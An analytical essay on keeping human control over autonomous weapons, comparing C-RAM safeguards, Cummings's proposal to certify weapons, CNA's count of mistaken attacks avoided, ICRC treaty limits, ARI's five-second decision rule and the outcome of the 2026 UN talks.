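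The gun fires only if the line of fire is outside every no-fire sector and the operator approves the shot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sectors fail to block one dangerous shot in 20 and the operator fails to notice one in five. If those failures are unrelated, one dangerous shot in 100 goes ahead. But if both checks depend on the same list of aircraft and a helicopter is missing from it, both may fail, and the figure could rise to one in 20. An operator who can hear the airfield's radio or see the sky is more likely to catch a dangerous shot that the sectors missed.

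The sectors reduce the gun's coverage. A helicopter crossing a kilometre from the gun at 70 metres a second moves 210 metres in three seconds, or about 12 degrees as seen from the gun. If its reported position can be three seconds old, the sector needs a 12-degree margin on each side, which blocks one-fifteenth of the horizon. Ten helicopters spread around the base could block two-thirds. With positions only half a second old, each sector could shrink to about 4 degrees. Better tracking of friendly aircraft therefore makes the defence both safer and more effective, which a slower or more hesitant operator rarely does.

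There is time for human approval here because mortar shells follow a high, slow arc. If a shell is in the air for 25 seconds, the radar needs 5 seconds and the gun has to start firing 5 seconds before impact, the operator has about 15 seconds to approve. C-RAM also uses ammunition that explodes in the air if it misses, so that fewer live rounds come down on nearby houses, a danger that neither the sectors nor the operator could deal with.

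There seems to be no public count of the shots either check has blocked, so the case for C-RAM depends more on its design than on its record.

### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings argues in Technology and Society that the debate puts too much weight on the moment of firing. She says a pilot about to release a bomb is in a poor position to exercise judgment while also flying the aircraft and watching for missiles. Even a perfectly attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. She thinks the most meaningful control is deciding beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

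Cummings proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate. The weapon's makers and buyers would have to prove through rigorous testing that it identifies such targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection for accidents their weapons cause on the battlefield. She thinks armed forces would be obliged to use autonomous targeting if it proved superior to humans.

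Cummings's test is strict. She accepts the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can strike a well-mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away, but says only a small percentage of targets are that predictable. In 2019 she judged that machine-learning software was far too unreliable to pick out moving targets. Such software has improved since, but a weapon that uses it would still have to pass her test.

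Passing it could take a great many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that:

*true error rate < about 3 / n*

Showing that a weapon errs less than once in 10,000 encounters therefore takes about 30,000 tests without an error, or about 47,000 with one error. Tasks that people do poorly require far fewer tests. If soldiers get one identification in 50 wrong, 150 tests without an error would be enough to show that the weapon does better. Certification is thus most practical for such tasks, although someone first has to measure how often people get them wrong.

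Tests also have to resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, cites the early image-recognition software in the Pentagon's Maven program. Developers had trained it on images from the American campaign in Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until they added satellite pictures of the terrain there. A simulator can run 30,000 cases overnight, but only cases that somebody thought to include. Cummings concedes that engineers do not know how to test such systems for possible errors. Under her own standard, people would have to keep choosing most moving targets until engineers learn how.

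Certifying the weapon would not have prevented one of the strikes Cummings cites. In May 1999, an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The planners meant to hit a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but their maps were faulty and their review missed the mistake. Cummings says responsibility is at least clear in such cases. Certifying the target file as strictly as the bomb would have been more useful.

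### Counting the mistakes avoided

In its 2018 report, CNA urged the states discussing autonomous weapons at the UN to judge safeguards by how many mistaken attacks they prevent across the whole targeting process, and to stop concentrating on who fires the weapon.

In May 2009 an attack at Bala Balouk, Afghanistan, killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, and the new commander of the international force, General Stanley McChrystal, made protecting civilians a priority. Planners began putting snipers in position before an operation so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. Surveillance crews studied normal life in an area so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. The force then caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or increase in its own casualties.

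An attack in Kunar province in May 2011 shows the kind of error such preparation is meant to prevent. American soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures digging on a ridge, one of them with what looked like a weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and they had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The resulting attack killed one girl and wounded four others. Knowing who usually cut grass on that ridge could have helped prevent the error, though a more careful look through a scope might not have.

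CNA also found that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras and small weapons. It blames a complicated chain of command and barriers to sharing information. The finding applies only to that time and place, but it is a reason not to judge any weapon by its hardware alone. Looking beyond the hardware also reveals simple precautions that a debate over who or what decides to fire would miss. For example, before a Patriot system shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003, planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base.

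Soldiers in Afghanistan still made the final decision, so these findings are evidence that preparation improves human judgment, not that it can replace a person at the moment of attack. The war also changed in other ways after 2009, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the new procedures. According to *Operationalising human control*, an article on the Australian military education site Grounded Curiosity, human input at earlier stages "cannot substitute" for control while the weapon is in use. The article suggests that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed, which would give up much of the time that autonomy saves.

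Another drawback of judging by results is that they are known only after people have died. CNA proposes a "crawl-walk-run" approach, which starts where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water or in air defence, and moves to harder settings as lessons accumulate. This is sensible but limited, because a good record against submarines is almost no evidence of how a weapon will behave in a market town.

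### Binding limits together with human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that writes many of these limits into law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on those that target people. For all others it wants:

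- limits on the types of target;
- limits on the duration, area and scale of operation;
- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene in time and switch the weapon off;
- where necessary, a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon.

A person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The ICRC therefore concludes that the law requires commanders to assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. This is feasible for 4 square kilometres of empty desert over 20 minutes, but close to impossible for 400 square kilometres of farmland over eight hours.

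An earlier recommendation, in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, was to limit targets to objects that are military "by nature". A warship always qualifies, but a house becomes a lawful target only because of how soldiers use it, and may stop being one when they leave.

The ICRC does not ask for human approval before every attack. A ship's missile defence with an attentive supervisor could meet its conditions, and current practice is close to meeting them. The first version of the ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and that a human operator supervises nearly all of these weapons. The ICRC worries that swarms, AI and a wider range of targets are eroding these practices.

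Critics can fairly question how much autonomy adds under such rules, since a force with an empty area, a short mission and a working link to a supervisor could often have asked that supervisor to approve each target. This objection is weak for missile defence, where the limits preserve the full speed advantage, but strong for a drone that hunts vehicles near a jammed front line, because requiring supervision rules out using the drone where it is most useful. The ICRC would accept that loss to protect civilians, but an army that is running out of pilots and radio frequencies may not.

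The proposal also leaves out software that only recommends targets, so it would not have applied to Lavender in Gaza or to the planning that led to the Minab school strike. Inspectors would find it hard to check whether a weapon stays within its limits, since its owner may be able to change the area, time and target list in minutes.

### A minimum time to decide

In April 2026 ARI proposed a simpler rule, under which Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission needed it, as long as they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to respond immediately would be exempt. ARI would also require AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon buys them, with a document listing their training data, known failures and the situations in which they should not be used.

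ARI chose five seconds partly on the basis of a laboratory study of drivers, which it cites as showing that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and keep improving it until about seven. ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum and a precondition for oversight, not a guarantee, but this is still hard to reconcile with its statement that operators cannot really override a machine when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. ARI also says that the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, whereas the British inquiry put it at about a minute.

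The exemptions weaken the rule considerably, because most of ARI's accident evidence comes from Patriot batteries, which would probably be exempt as urgent defence. Outside missile defence, five seconds is a very short minimum. The Israeli officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target would have easily met it. The proposal also leaves open whether the weapon may fire if the operator does nothing for five seconds. ARI says it wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, so the law would have to state that the weapon may not fire if the operator doesn't respond.

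The rule's main merit is that someone would have to justify each exception. A law could still require this if it replaced the single minimum with one for each weapon, based on surprise tests of that weapon's crews.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. They met again in Geneva in late summer 2026 (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*). A review conference in November was to decide what to do next.

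That conference ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so opposition from a few of its 128 member states, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia still held that existing law is sufficient and raised procedural objections.

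Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. The Stop Killer Robots headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests firm backing, but Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, which is a looser commitment.

The compromise gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

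Drafting the text before settling its legal force may help, because governments can argue over actual limits on area, time and targets. They may also accept strong wording because they expect it to remain voluntary. The United States or Russia could still block a binding version in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia moved to leave it.
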